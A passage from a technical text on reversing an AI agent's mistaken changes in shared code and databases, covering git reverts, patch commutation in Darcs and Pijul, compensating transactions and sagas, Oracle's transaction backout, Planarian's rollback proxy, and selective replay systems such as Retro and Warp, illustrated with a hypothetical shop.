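Reverting the same change separately on two branches causes a related problem. In the example from Microsoft's *I did that merge-as-cherry-pick thing, but my change still didn’t merge correctly*, a file contains the word "berry" on both branches. The main branch changes it to "apple", while the other branch reverts "berry" and later restores it. The second branch then has no net change, so the merge keeps "apple" and silently drops "berry", the word that was wanted. Several agents could easily cause this by each reverting the same bad commit on their own branches. It is safer for one agent to revert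 the commit and for the others to merge that revert.

Torvalds and Hamano recommend, where possible, finding the commit that caused the fault and fixing or reverting it instead of reverting the whole merge. Reverting the merge makes later faults harder to trace because it puts the reverse of everything on the branch into one large commit.

Some teams use a *squash merge*, which turns a branch into a single ordinary commit. This avoids the trap, since Git doesn't record the two branches as joined. However, if the agent made forty changes and two were wrong, the main branch has no separate commits for those two.

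### Patches that can change places

Darcs and Pijul, two less common version control systems, treat a project as a collection of *patches*, each recording one set of changes. Both remove a patch by swapping it past every later one, much as Prakash and Knister's selective undo does with document edits. This works only if the patch *commutes* with the later ones.

Suppose patch A came first and patch B second. They commute if there are versions of them, B′ and A′, that make the same changes in the opposite order and give the same files:

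A · B = B′ · A′

For example, if A adds a line near the top of a file and B then changes line 10, B′ changes line 9. The program can then remove A′ from the end of the history. Pijul gives pieces of text permanent identifiers, as text CRDTs do, so it doesn't have to adjust line numbers.

If patch B changes a line that patch A added, no version of B can apply without A, because the line would not exist. B therefore depends on A, and anyone who removes A must remove B too. A patch C that commutes with both can stay. The program moves A and B together past C to the end of the history, then removes them.

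Git, by contrast, attempts a revert whether or not the changes commute, and leaves any textual conflict for a person to resolve. In the Pijul forum thread *How to cherry pick?*, a user wanted to copy a change between branches as Git allows, and the quoted reply was that this kind of merge "is not even defined" in Pijul. Pijul's rule gives more predictable results, but Git's may save work when the conflict is easy to resolve.

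If patch A commutes past everything after it, removing it gives the same text as applying the other patches to a project that never contained A. The resulting program may still not work. The agent's `delivery_days` function and Mira's call to it are in different files, so their patches commute, and Darcs would remove the function without a warning.

Under this rule, a patch can also depend on another in a way that hardly matters. If Mira corrects a spelling mistake in a comment that the agent wrote, her patch depends on the agent's. If she recorded an important repair to the checkout page in the same patch, removing the agent's patch would also remove the repair. Recording the two changes in separate patches would prevent this.

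Darcs also lets people declare dependencies by hand when they record a patch. Mira could declare that her call needs the agent's function, and Darcs would then keep the two patches together. An agent could declare dependencies automatically by checking which commit or patch introduced each function it calls, but it would miss assumptions that don't appear in the code as names.

### Reverting a chain of commits

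An agent's commits are often mixed with other people's. Suppose the history of the shop's website is:

1. The agent adds `delivery_days`.
2. Mira calls it from the checkout page.
3. The agent changes the function to allow for public holidays.
4. Mira corrects a phone number.
5. The agent changes the function again, to add islands.

To remove all three agent commits, the user should revert commit 5 first, then 3, then 1. Starting with commit 1 would cause a textual conflict, because Git would have to delete a function that later commits had changed. Reverting from newest to oldest avoids this unless somebody else has edited the agent's lines. The user should list the three commits individually, because a range from 1 to 5 would also revert Mira's work.

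It helps to do this on a temporary branch. When a change broke the building of Git with an older compiler, Hamano (2005), in *How to revert an existing commit*, used a temporary branch and a tag, which is a fixed label for a commit, so that the original state stayed available for comparison. The order of work is then:

1. Build the program and run the tests before reverting anything, to find out what already fails.
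2. Search the code for uses of every function, class or setting that the agent's commits added or renamed.
3. Revert the newest agent commit, then build and test again.
4. Repeat this for each older agent commit.
5. Bring in anything that others have added meanwhile, and run the build and tests once more before sharing the result.

Testing after each revert shows which one caused a failure. In the example, reverting commits 5 and 3 should leave the checkout page working, but reverting commit 1 breaks it. Sometimes commits work only as a set, so tests fail when only some of them have been reverted, even though the final result is sound. The `--no-commit` option lets the user combine several reverts and test them together, but this makes it harder to tell which revert caused a failure.

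The search in step 2 can be partly automated. Wuensche and colleagues built a program that maps which parts of the code call which others and looks for changes connected by those calls. It found 62% of SAP HANA's known build conflicts without compiling anything. Crystal, a tool by Brun and colleagues, merges developers' work in background copies, then builds and tests the result. A team could likewise test reverting each recent agent commit in a scratch copy every night to see when other code has started to depend on it.

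When a revert breaks later code, the team can remove that code, adapt it, or keep the agent's commit and correct the mistake in a new one, which is called a *forward fix*. If the agent's commit added a function, `delivery_days`, that gives the wrong number for islands, and fourteen files now call it, reverting the commit would break all fourteen. Changing one line inside the function would correct the number everywhere it is used.

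Developers usually adapt code when they can. In Shen and Meng's sample, they resolved 95 of the 100 build conflicts by making extra edits to the merged program. These edits usually resembled ones a developer had already made on one of the branches. *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (Towqir, He and colleagues, 2025) presents BuCoR, a tool that uses the edits on each branch as examples. If one branch renames a class, BuCoR finds how that branch updated existing uses of the class and makes similar edits to new uses on the other branch. It also has general rules for common conflicts.

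The tool BuCoR correctly resolved 34 of 88 real build conflicts. Its example-based method offered solutions for 28 conflicts and matched the developers' own in 21, while its rule-based method offered solutions for 51 and matched in 20. The example-based method was therefore more reliable when examples were available. Reverting an agent's mistaken renaming would provide many examples, because the revert restores the old name in code that existed before the renaming and so shows how to change code written since. Someone would still have to check the results, because a quarter of the example-based solutions differed from the developers'.

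A forward fix corrects the faults people have found and leaves the rest of the agent's code running, so it is a poor choice when nobody knows everything that is wrong with the commit. If the agent misunderstood the whole task or changed security settings without a clear reason, reverting the commit is worth the work of repairing the code that depends on it. A forward fix is better when the mistake is small and well understood and many people already use the surrounding code.

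## Reversing committed changes to a database

A database usually accepts an incorrect undo, because 100 and 95 are both valid stock figures. The mistake may stay hidden until somebody counts the stock, whereas a compiler or a test can often catch a revert that breaks a program.

In the shop, subtracting the false delivery of 20 units from the current stock of 115 gives the right figure, 95, while writing back the pre-image of 100 loses Agent B's sale. But subtraction could also give the wrong figure if the later change had been of a different type.

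### When an inverse operation is safe

An inverse operation is safe if it commutes with every later change to the same item. Subtracting 20 commutes with subtracting 5, so the inverse has the same effect as if it had run straight after the false delivery and cancelled it:

100 + 20 − 5 − 20 = 100 + 20 − 20 − 5 = 95

This would still work after a thousand sales, as long as each one only subtracted from the figure. Other changes don't commute with a subtraction:

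| After the false delivery | Stock now | Writing back 100 | Subtracting 20 | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B sells 5 units | 115 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Agent B sells 5 units, then Mira counts the shelf and enters 95 | 95 | 100 | 75 | 95 |
| Mira starts counting in pairs and halves the figure | 60 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Agent B records an order for 110 units | 10 | 100 | −10 | somebody has to decide |

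Mira's shelf count has already removed the error. If she halves the figure instead, she also halves the error, so the correct way to undo it is to subtract 10 pairs. A recovery program could make that adjustment if the log recorded the halving as an operation instead of just the new number.

In the last row, a database that doesn't allow negative stock would reject the subtraction. The error is useful because it shows that someone promised goods based on the false delivery, and somebody now has to buy more stock or reduce the order. A program that set the figure to 0 instead would hide the problem, and the customer would still expect 110 units from a shop that has 100.

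It also matters how the agent wrote its change. Compare these two commands:

`UPDATE products SET stock = stock + 20 WHERE id = 7`

`UPDATE products SET stock = 120 WHERE id = 7`

An agent might read a stock of 100, add 20 itself, and then use a command that sets the stock to 120. If Agent B's sale committed between the read and the write, the command would erase the sale's effect on the stock before anyone tried to undo anything. The log would also contain only two numbers, so a recovery program would have to guess that the agent had meant to add 20. Giving the agent a "record a delivery" tool that takes a quantity avoids both problems.

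### When someone has since changed the price

Suppose Agent A raised the price from 40 to 60, and Mira then set it to 55. Writing back 40 would overwrite her change, and subtracting 20 would give 35, a price nobody chose. The conditional update described earlier restores 40 only if the price is still 60, so it would leave Mira's 55 in place.

The price should probably stay at 55, because Mira has already replaced the wrong value of 60. But she may have calculated 55 by taking 5 off that wrong value, so the recovery program should notify her of what happened instead of just reporting that there was nothing to undo. Any quotes written while the price was 60 still need correcting.

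The same check would be too strict for the stock count. The count is now 115, not the 120 that Agent A left, so the check would block a correct subtraction.

### Sagas

Database researchers developed the theory of compensating actions for long transactions, which hold on to parts of the database and delay shorter ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Other people's transactions can run between these. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. If the third step of a saga fails, for example, the database compensates for the second step and then the first.

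An agent's task resembles a saga, since each tool call usually commits separately and other people see the result at once. However, the tools often have no compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes agent frameworks that prompt the model to recover from a failure and rely on it to work out what it needs from its context and the tool descriptions. It also criticises SagaLLM, which applies sagas to groups of agents, for relying on prompts to choose each compensating action and its inputs, since a model can hallucinate either. A developer who writes a "record a delivery" tool could write the matching "cancel a delivery" tool at the same time and test both.

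Compensation leaves traces that an exact rollback would not. Colombo and Pace point out in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* that a bank account that received a transfer and then sent it back differs from one that never had either transfer, even if the bank charges no fee. In the shop, the stock total may be right after the correction, but a report that counts deliveries would include one that never came unless whoever writes the report excludes cancelled deliveries.

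A compensating action also has to finish once it starts, so a program must retry it after a crash. The retry can safely set the price to 40 again, but subtracting 20 from the stock a second time would make the count wrong. To prevent this, the program can record the ID of the cancelled delivery in a table that allows no duplicates, in the same transaction as the subtraction. If the first attempt succeeded, the second fails without changing the stock.

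### The condition for an exact result

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) is about undoing a transaction without undoing others that used its results. It gives the conditions under which the database ends up as if the unwanted transaction had never run.

Let S be the starting state, T the unwanted transaction, D the later transactions that depend on it, and C the compensating transaction. As before, S · T means the state after T has run in S. The result is exact if

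S · T · D · C = S · D

This holds if every operation in D commutes with every operation in C. The proof has two steps:

1. Because they commute, C can move ahead of D, so S · T · D · C = S · T · C · D.
2. C directly after T cancels it, which leaves S · D.

The second step relies on the basic requirement that a compensating transaction C must simply undo T if nobody has used T's results. Korth and colleagues also require that other transactions read the database as it was either before the compensation or after it. Otherwise Agent B could read the corrected price together with the uncorrected stock.

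The proof also assumes that D would have performed the same operations if T had never run. If Agent B didn't reorder because of the false figure of 120, for example, subtracting 20 corrects the figure but doesn't place the missing order.

This limitation is serious for agents, because they make a decision at almost every step. The condition may hold for a single tool call, such as recording a sale that a customer has already agreed to, but it will rarely hold for a whole session in which the agent reads data and chooses what to do next.

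For such cases, Korth and colleagues define a weaker standard, in which the result must keep chosen properties that would have held without T but can differ in other ways. Suppose Agent A wrongly reserves 98 of the shop's 100 units, and the shop's software then refuses a customer who wants 5. Cancelling the reservation makes all 100 units available again. Without the mistake, the shop would have sold 5 and had 95 left. Both results satisfy the rule that stock can't fall below 0, so the compensation meets the weaker standard. If the software logged the refusal, Mira can still call the customer.

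A compensating transaction can also correct values that others calculated from the mistake, if its developer knows how they calculated them. Agent B multiplied the price by 10, so the transaction can change the quote from 600 to 400. If Agent C's forecast is the sum of all open quotes, the transaction can subtract 200 from the forecast too. This works only until the customer receives the quote.

### Oracle's transaction backout

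Oracle's database has a built-in selective undo called `TRANSACTION_BACKOUT`. The user names one or more committed transactions, and the database creates and runs compensating transactions for them while other people keep working. According to Oracle, it recognises three ways in which a later transaction can depend on an earlier one:

- Both changed the same row.
- The earlier one deleted a row, and the later one reused its primary key, the value that identifies a row.
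- The earlier one changed a value that rows in another table refer to, and the later one changed such a reference.

Reading a value isn't on the list, so Oracle finds no connection between the price and the quote.

Oracle's *DBMS_FLASHBACK* manual page describes four options the user can choose from. `NOCASCADE`, the default, stops with an error if any dependent transaction exists. `NOCASCADE_FORCE` undoes the chosen transactions and ignores the dependent ones. `NONCONFLICT_ONLY` undoes only the changes to rows without a conflict. `CASCADE` undoes the dependent transactions too, starting with the latest.

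Suppose the product's price, stock and description are all in one row, and Agent A changed the price and stock in a single transaction. Applying Oracle's rules to the example gives these results:

| Option | Price | Stock | Description | Quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `NOCASCADE` | 60 | 115 | Mira's text | 600 |
| `NOCASCADE_FORCE` | 40 | 100 | Mira's text | 600 |
| `NONCONFLICT_ONLY` | 60 | 115 | Mira's text | 600 |
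| `CASCADE` | 40 | 100 | old text | 600 |
| Right result | 40 | 95 | Mira's text | 400 |

The default changes nothing, because Mira's new description is in the row that Agent A changed and therefore counts as dependent. `NONCONFLICT_ONLY` changes nothing either, because that row is the only one Agent A touched.

Forcing the undo loses the sale because Oracle's undo commands write back old values. In an example from the manual, a transaction adds 100 to a salary of 555. The undo command sets the salary to 555 instead of subtracting 100. In the same way, the stock goes back to 100 regardless of what Agent B has sold.

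`CASCADE` does the most damage. It removes Mira's description and the sale, which were both correct, and keeps the quote, the only later change that was incorrect.

### Storing data so that it is easier to undo

The results would be much better if the shop stored its data differently. Suppose the price and the description are in separate tables, and the stock is a list of movements, each in its own row:

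| Movement | Units |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | +100 |
| Delivery recorded by Agent A | +20 |
| Sale recorded by Agent B | −5 |

The software adds up the rows whenever someone asks for the stock. To undo the delivery, Oracle only has to delete Agent A's row, and the total becomes 95. Nobody has changed that row or the price since, so the default option finds no dependent transactions and works. The price is then 40, the stock is 95, and Mira's description is still there, which leaves only the quote wrong.

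This works because separate rows can be added in any order with the same result, so even an undo with no special handling for addition gives the right total. The conflict would return if the software also kept a running total in the product's row, as many programs do for speed.

Oracle offers another solution for numbers that many people change at once. A developer can mark a column as "reservable", which Oracle says lets several transactions add to or subtract from its values without blocking each other, under conditions the developer sets, such as "never below 0". According to Oracle's *Developing Applications with Sagas*, the database also records these updates and automatically compensates for them if a saga is rolled back. This helps if somebody notices the false delivery while the saga is still open. A mistake found the next day would probably need a separate correction.

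### Reused keys and other limits of backout

Undoing a deletion can fail if someone has reused the deleted row's key. In another part of the salary example, the faulty transaction deletes an employee called Mike, whose employee number is 111. A later transaction gives that number to a new employee, Tom.

Under Oracle's rules, forcing the undo would fail because it would restore Mike as number 111, which Tom has. `CASCADE` would delete Tom and restore Mike. `NONCONFLICT_ONLY` would remove the Finance department without restoring Mike. If both men work there, somebody has to give one of them a new number, which none of the options can do.

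Running Oracle's undo commands by hand can also fail because some of them find a row by its physical address, and a restored row may get a new address. In this example, the first command restores Mike's row with the wrong salary of 655, and a later one corrects the salary at the old address. If Mike's row is now at a different address, the later command won't correct his salary.

The backout procedure is safer because it doesn't commit its own changes. It locks the affected rows until the user commits or cancels. Mira could look at the stock, notice that the sale is missing and subtract 5 before committing, so nobody else would see the wrong figure. However, nobody else can change those rows while she checks.

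An administrator also has to prepare the database before the mistake happens. Oracle needs extra logging to find dependencies, and still more to track references between tables. Oracle warns that tracking these references may not be worth the loss of speed in a database with very many of them. Oracle's error page *OCI-55511* explains that without the right logging, a backout can miss a dependency and then fail when it breaks one of the database's rules. Backout also can't reverse changes to a table's structure, and it doesn't support tables with certain types of large text column, so a shop that stored its product descriptions in such a column couldn't use backout on that table.

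### How Planarian undoes an agent's database calls

A service that an agent uses through MCP may not offer any undo. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, add one from outside. Their program, Planarian, includes a proxy that sits between the agent and the database's MCP server and intercepts each call. When the agent sends an SQL command that changes data, the proxy runs three commands in one transaction:

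1. It saves the pre-image of the rows that the agent's command will change.
2. It runs the agent's command.
3. It records the keys of the rows that the command affected.

To roll back, Planarian undoes the calls in reverse order. It uses the pre-images to restore rows that the agent changed or deleted, and the keys to delete rows that the agent added. If it can't make a command reversible, it rejects the command without running it.

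Planarian also restores the agent's files and running programs to the same moment. If an agent has corrected some database records and written a report about the changes, a rollback removes both the corrections and the report. The agent keeps its context, with a note added about the rollback, so it can learn from the failed attempt.

Planarian adds little time to an agent's tasks. Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's requests during 50 tasks on a PostgreSQL database and replayed them with and without Planarian. Saving a restore point after each request and rolling back added 3% to the total time. Database calls took 1.3 times as long, but they were such a small part of each task that this added less than 0.3%.

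### When other people use the same database

Planarian guarantees consistency only if other users of the service don't affect the data that the agent reads and changes. In the shop, everyone works on the same product record. The proxy has a lock that keeps the calls passing through it in order, but Mira and Agent B can still change the database by another route.

If Agent A used Planarian and the shop rolled back both its changes, the price would return to 40 and the stock to 100, which would lose the sale. If the pre-image contained the whole row, the rollback would also erase Mira's description. If Agent A had added a new product and Mira had then written a description for it in the same row, the rollback would delete the product along with her text. None of this would cause an error, since each command would do what the log specified.

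A proxy of this kind could even erase a sale that came before the agent's change:

1. The proxy saves the pre-image, a stock of 100.
2. Agent B's sale commits, and the stock falls to 95.
3. Agent A's command adds 20, which gives 115.
4. A rollback writes back 100, although the stock was 95 just before Agent A changed it.

Putting the proxy's three commands in one transaction doesn't prevent this by itself. Under PostgreSQL's default setting, each command in a transaction reads the latest committed data, so a sale can commit between the first command and the second. The proxy has to lock the row when it saves the pre-image, or use a stricter setting that makes PostgreSQL abort the transaction if somebody else has changed the row.

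Sending everyone's changes through the same proxy wouldn't solve the problem either. Planarian undoes every call logged after the chosen point, so the rollback would become a full restore. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this kind of situation as an open problem: when several agents' actions interleave, compensating for one agent may require coordination with the others.

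### Which condition the undo should check

Planarian records which rows the agent's command affected but not the values it left in them, so it can't detect whether they have changed since. Saving those values as well would let it check for later changes before it writes anything back.

The next decision is what exactly to check. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines this for new actions by agents. It compares checks that the data is still fresh, either across the whole system or only where the agent read it, with checks of a specific condition. Undo involves a similar choice, and in the shop the results would be:

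| Condition for the undo | Price | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the database has changed | refused | refused |
| Nobody else has changed the row | refused | refused |
| The value is still the one Agent A left | restored to 40 | refused, because 115 isn't 120 |
| There are at least 20 units to subtract | does not apply | corrected to 95 |

The first two conditions protect everyone's work, but in a busy shop they would block nearly every undo. Mira's new description alone would stop the price from going back to 40. Checking only the value the undo will change is much more practical for prices, names and other things that people overwrite.

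For the stock, the last condition prevents a negative figure but not the error after a shelf count. The software could store the time of the last count and include it in the command:

`UPDATE products SET stock = stock - 20 WHERE id = 7 AND stock >= 20 AND last_count < '10:05'`

Here 10:05 is the time of the false delivery. If Mira has counted the shelf since then, the command changes nothing.

Checking each call separately also handles changes that alternate between the agent and a person. Suppose Agent A raises the price from 40 to 60, Mira sets it to 55, and Agent A then raises it to 70. Planarian's reverse order would restore 55 and then 40, erasing Mira's change. With a check, the first undo restores 55 because the price is still 70. The second undo requires a price of 60, so it stops and leaves Mira's 55 in place.

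If one check fails, it is usually best to stop the whole rollback and ask someone. Planarian already undoes database changes before it restores the agent's files, so if it ran all the database undos in one transaction, stopping at a failed check would leave the files and the database in agreement.

None of these checks would flag the quote, because Agent A never wrote to it. Changing it to 400 requires either a compensating transaction that includes Agent B's formula or a way to rerun Agent B's work with the right price.

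## Replaying other people's work without the agent's actions

Replay corrects later work without a separate formula for each mistake. Someone restores a state from before the agent's error, omits or corrects the bad actions, and reruns everybody else's recorded actions. Work that relied on the error now runs on the right values, which is how the quote can change from 600 to 400.

### Replay in the shop

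Suppose the shop's software has logged every request since the 10:00 snapshot. Suppose also that Agent B drafted the quote with a tool that takes a product and a number of units and calculates the total itself. The recovery then goes like this:

1. Save the present state and restore the snapshot. The price is 40, the stock is 100, the description is the old one and there is no quote.
2. Skip Agent A's price change and false delivery.
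3. Run Mira's edit again, which brings back her description.
4. Run Agent B's request for a quote for 10 units again. The tool reads a price of 40 and writes 400.
5. Run the sale of 5 units again, which leaves a stock of 95.

All four values are now right, and replaying Agent C's forecast would correct that too.

The result depends on how the log describes each action:

| Entry in the log | Result of replaying it |
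|---|---|
| Set the quote to 600 | 600 |
| Draft a quote for 10 units at the current price | 400 |
| Set the stock to 115 | 115 |
| Record a sale of 5 units | 95 |

Replaying an entry that contains only the final value brings the mistake back, because the value already includes it. Agents often do the arithmetic themselves. If Agent B had multiplied 60 by 10 and passed the total to the tool, the log would contain only the 600, and Agent B would have to redo the job.

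### An email server that can rewind

In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) describe an email server they built that recovers this way. It was meant for administrators who, for example, set up a spam filter wrongly and find out days later that people have lost mail. In the rewind step, the system restores a snapshot of the whole server. In the repair step, the administrator fixes whatever went wrong, with no limits on what to change. In the replay step, the system repeats the mail deliveries and the users' actions.

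A program in front of the server records each request before the server processes it. Brown and Patterson call such a record a *verb*. It contains what the user asked for instead of what the server did, because a misconfigured server may have done the wrong thing. A message that the server wrongly rejected is therefore still in the log, so delivery can be retried.

Verbs must also refer to objects by names that stay valid after the repair. Email programs often refer to a message by its position in a folder, so if the repair removes an earlier message, replaying "delete message 7" deletes the wrong one. The system avoids this by giving each message a permanent identifier. The shop would need permanent identifiers for its quotes too, because leaving out a quote that Agent A had created would otherwise renumber all the later ones.

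Brown and Patterson tested the server with 10,000 simulated users at peak load. Recording added about half a second to a typical mail-reading session, and they estimated that a 120 GB disk could hold three weeks of log. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. Replay ran 1.3 times as fast as the requests originally arrived, so half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay. They measured only speed and storage, not whether administrators recovered from mistakes more successfully.

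During a recovery, users can read their mailboxes on the server but not change them, and new mail waits until the recovery is over.

### Results that people have already seen

A replay can change something that a user has already read. If the administrator corrects the spam filter, a message that was in someone's inbox may be gone after the replay. Brown and Patterson's system keeps a hash of what it showed each user and compares it with the result of the replay. If a message has changed or disappeared, the system puts an explanation and an apology in the user's mailbox. It ignores added messages and changes of order, which email programs usually hide by sorting.

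People also act on what they read. Suppose Mira deleted Agent B's quote because 600 was too much for that customer. After the replay the quote is 400, and she might have kept it. The email system can't detect why a user deleted something, so if the content has changed, it typically cancels the deletion and notifies the user. The quote would stay, and Mira could delete it again. The system treats overwriting the same way, so the worst outcome is usually some extra tidying up.

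The system also doesn't replay a request if the user has already seen it fail. If a user tried to create a folder, saw an error message and chose another name, replaying the first attempt on a repaired server would create a folder that nobody needs any more. The shop would need this rule if a false reservation had made the software turn a customer away, because replaying the order could sell goods to someone who has since bought them elsewhere.

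Brown and Patterson delay the final failure notice for rejected mail, typically by four hours, to gain time for a repair. The sender immediately gets a message that delivery has failed but the server will keep trying. If the administrator fixes the server before the delay ends, the mail arrives and the sender has no failure to react to.

### Rerunning only what changed

Replaying everything is slow if someone discovers the mistake a week later. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, a system that reruns only the actions whose inputs have changed. Retro is designed for computers that an attacker has broken into, but it can also undo an administrator's mistake.

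Retro keeps an *action history graph*, a dependency graph that also records enough about each action to run it again and to check whether its inputs are still the same. The repair has four steps:

1. Retro restores the files that the bad action changed and replaces the action with one that does nothing.
2. It runs legitimate later writes to those files again, so that people keep their edits.
3. For each later action that read a restored file, it compares what the action would read now with what it read originally.
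4. If the inputs match, Retro keeps the old result. If they differ, it runs the action again and then checks whatever read the new result.

The comparison shows whether the mistake made any difference, which an ordinary dependency graph does not. Suppose Agent B's tool read the shop's price but then used a fixed contract price of 45 for this customer. A dependency graph would mark both the quote and Agent C's forecast. Retro would rerun the quote, get 450 again, and leave the forecast alone.

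Retro can also rerun part of a program. When a login has read a changed password file, for example, Retro reruns only the function that looks up one user's entry, so it doesn't need Taser's white list. If the result is the same as before, Retro keeps the rest of the login. In one real attack, Retro had to repair 1 process and 4 files. Without comparing inputs, it would have repaired 430 processes and 274 files.

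Rerunning an action can cause unwanted changes unrelated to the mistake. In one test, an attacker created an account before the administrator created one for a user, Alice. With the attacker's account gone, the computer would have given Alice a different user number, and Retro would have had to rerun her entire session. Kim and colleagues made the program try her old number first.

Retro removed the unwanted changes in all ten test scenarios, including the six from the Taser study. Six of the ten needed no help from a person. In two, someone had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the other two, someone had to redo work by hand. In the database attack, where Taser had lost the later records, Retro restored the database and reran a legitimate user's update script, so that user's changes survived.

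Retro's overhead depends heavily on the workload. It slowed a conference website's server by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. On computers that constantly ran many small operations, the slowdown was 89% to 127%, with 100 to 150 GB of logs a day. Repair can be quick. Removing one bad line from a log file took 0.3 seconds when little else had happened, and 4.7 seconds when the history was 10,000 times longer.

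### Repairing a web application while people use it

Retro treats a database as a file, so it has to roll back the whole database. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, which works with single rows. Warp's *time-travel database* keeps every version of each row and records when each version was valid. A rerun query can then read an old version of one row without Warp restoring the whole table to that time.

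An administrator can start a repair by giving Warp a corrected program file and a past date from which to apply it. Warp then uses the corrected file to rerun the page requests that used the faulty one. The fault didn't affect requests that give the same result. If a result differs, Warp also reruns whatever depended on it, so the administrator doesn't have to find the damage first. If an agent had introduced a wrong discount formula into the shop's website, someone could correct the formula as of last Monday and let Warp find the affected orders.

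Warp also replays what people did in their browsers, using an extension that records which part of the page each action involved. "Typed this into the description box" still makes sense if the repair has changed the rest of the page, whereas "clicked 300 pixels from the top" might not. For typed text, Warp uses a three-way merge, as `git revert` does. Chandra and colleagues tested this on eight users who had edited wiki pages after an attack. When the attacker had only added text to a page, Warp restored every user's edit without asking anyone. With the merge turned off, all eight edits caused conflicts. When the attacker had overwritten the whole page, all eight caused conflicts even with the merge on.

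In the main test, 100 simulated users worked on a copy of MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. Five scenarios were attacks, and in the sixth an administrator gave someone editing rights by mistake. Warp repaired all six. Repairing four of the attacks caused no conflicts, and repairing the fifth caused conflicts for three users. Undoing the administrator's mistake caused one conflict, for the person who had used the editing rights.

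The time a repair takes depends much more on how far the fault has spread than on the size of the site:

| Repair | Page visits rerun | Server time for the original work | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a few users, 100 users in all | 14 of 1,011 | 180 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Same attack, 5,000 users in all | 14 of 50,011 | 8,862 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Fault in the login page, 100 users in all | 1,005 of 1,005 | 175 seconds | 1,645 seconds |

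The fault in the login page affected everyone, so Warp had to rerun everything. This took more than nine times as long as the original work. Chandra and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to their unoptimised program. Even so, selective replay offers no advantage if an agent has changed something that every later action uses.

People can keep working during the repair because Warp builds the repaired database as a separate *generation*. It applies their new changes to that generation as well, then briefly pauses the site and switches to the repaired version. In normal use, Warp reduced the number of pages the server could handle by 24% to 27%, and stored 2 to 3.2 GB a day under constant full load. While a repair was running, that number of pages fell by a further 24% to 30%.

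Busy servers handle many requests at once, which makes it hard to tell which request changed a particular file or record. *Ancora* (2025), a recovery system for web applications, deals with this by isolating the full sequence of system calls that a single malicious request triggered.

### When replay has to ask someone

Warp stops replaying a user's actions when one of them no longer makes sense. For example, if Agent A had wrongly created a product and Mira had then edited it, a replay without Agent A's action would give her no product to edit. Warp repairs everything else, treating the user's later requests as unchanged for now. When the user next logs in, it shows them the old page, the repaired page and the action that failed. In the prototype, the only option was to cancel the page visit, and the user had to make any other correction by hand.

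Undoing one person's action can cause conflicts for others, so Warp limits who may do it. An administrator can start a repair that would cause conflicts for other users, but an ordinary user can't unless the repair resolves a conflict that Warp has already reported to that user. A shop could apply the same rule to agents, letting an agent undo its own mistake only if nobody else would have to resolve conflicts afterwards.

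A person may also have to step in when output has left the system. If a user's screen would have looked different, Retro emails the user the differences. If a program would have sent different data over the network, Retro offers a choice of ignoring the difference, sending the new data, or having someone redo the exchange by hand. In one test, an attacker had replaced the computer's login program, so every later session needed to be redone. Kim and colleagues admit that redoing them all wouldn't be practical on a real system.

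In the shop, Agent B may already have emailed the quote to the customer. Replay changes the stored quote to 400, but the customer still has the email with the 600 quote, so Agent B, or preferably Mira, has to send a correction. The replay must not send the old email again. If the customer has already accepted the price of 600, somebody has to decide whether to give money back.

A replay that finishes without conflicts can still be wrong. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who originally saw a balance of $1,000 that should have been $2,000. The customer's clicks work on the corrected page, so Warp reports no conflict, although the customer might have acted differently. A developer can write a rule that treats such a difference as a conflict, but Warp has none by default. If Mira saw the price of 60 and typed in 66, Warp would type 66 again into a page that now shows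 40. Brown and Patterson cancel a change when the information behind it has changed, which is safer here because Mira would at least find out.

### Repair across several services

*Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) presented Aire, which spreads a repair from one web service to others even if some of them are unavailable at the time. The paper's example is an online shop connected to outside services for customer records, accounting, electronic signatures and invoices.

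Suppose the accounting service has copied the quote of 600 and is offline when the shop starts its repair. The shop can go ahead rather than leave its own price wrong, but then its quote will be 400 while the accounts show 600 until the correction arrives. Any report that uses both in the meantime will have mismatched figures, so people need to know which services have finished their repairs. Chandra and colleagues therefore also had to work out what consistency Aire could guarantee during a repair.

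Aire recovered from four realistic attacks, one based on a real fault in Facebook's login system. On Askbot, a question-and-answer website, it used 19% to 30% more processor time and stored 6 to 9 KB for each request. The shop could use Aire only if the accounting company could also receive and apply the repair.

### When the replayed worker is a language model

These systems mostly rerun ordinary programs, which usually do the same thing when they get the same input. Where a program used the time or a random number, Warp supplies the recorded value. Warp guarantees only a result that could have occurred without the attack, which may not be the one closest to what people had before. This guarantee is much weaker with language models, because Agent B could write a different quote every time it ran, even if nothing had changed.

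Replaying an agent's work can mean rerunning its recorded tool calls without using the model. It can also mean returning the model to an earlier point and giving it the corrected information so that it generates new tool calls.

| | Replaying recorded actions | Asking the agent to decide again |
|---|---|---|
| What runs | the old tool calls | the model, then any tool calls it chooses |
| Quote, if Agent B did the sum itself | 600 | probably 400 |
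| Sale of 5 units | recorded exactly as before | Agent B may change it or leave it out |
| Cost | small | new model calls |

The customer had already agreed to the sale, so replaying the recorded action is right. The quote needs a new decision because Agent B based its total on the wrong price. But the model might also offer a discount this time or ask the customer a question first. Either could be reasonable, so there may be no single correct result to compare with.

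A recovery program could combine the two by using Retro's comparison to keep the model's recorded answer where the input is unchanged and call the model again only where the input differs. But an agent's context includes its own earlier output, so once one answer changes, even only in wording, every later step in the session has a changed input.

Comparing tool calls instead of text would stop some of this. If Agent B explains itself differently but makes the same call with the same inputs, nothing outside the agent has changed, and other people's work can stay. Similarly, if a program that Retro is rerunning starts a second program exactly as it did originally, Retro doesn't rerun the second program.

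### Repairing an agent's memory

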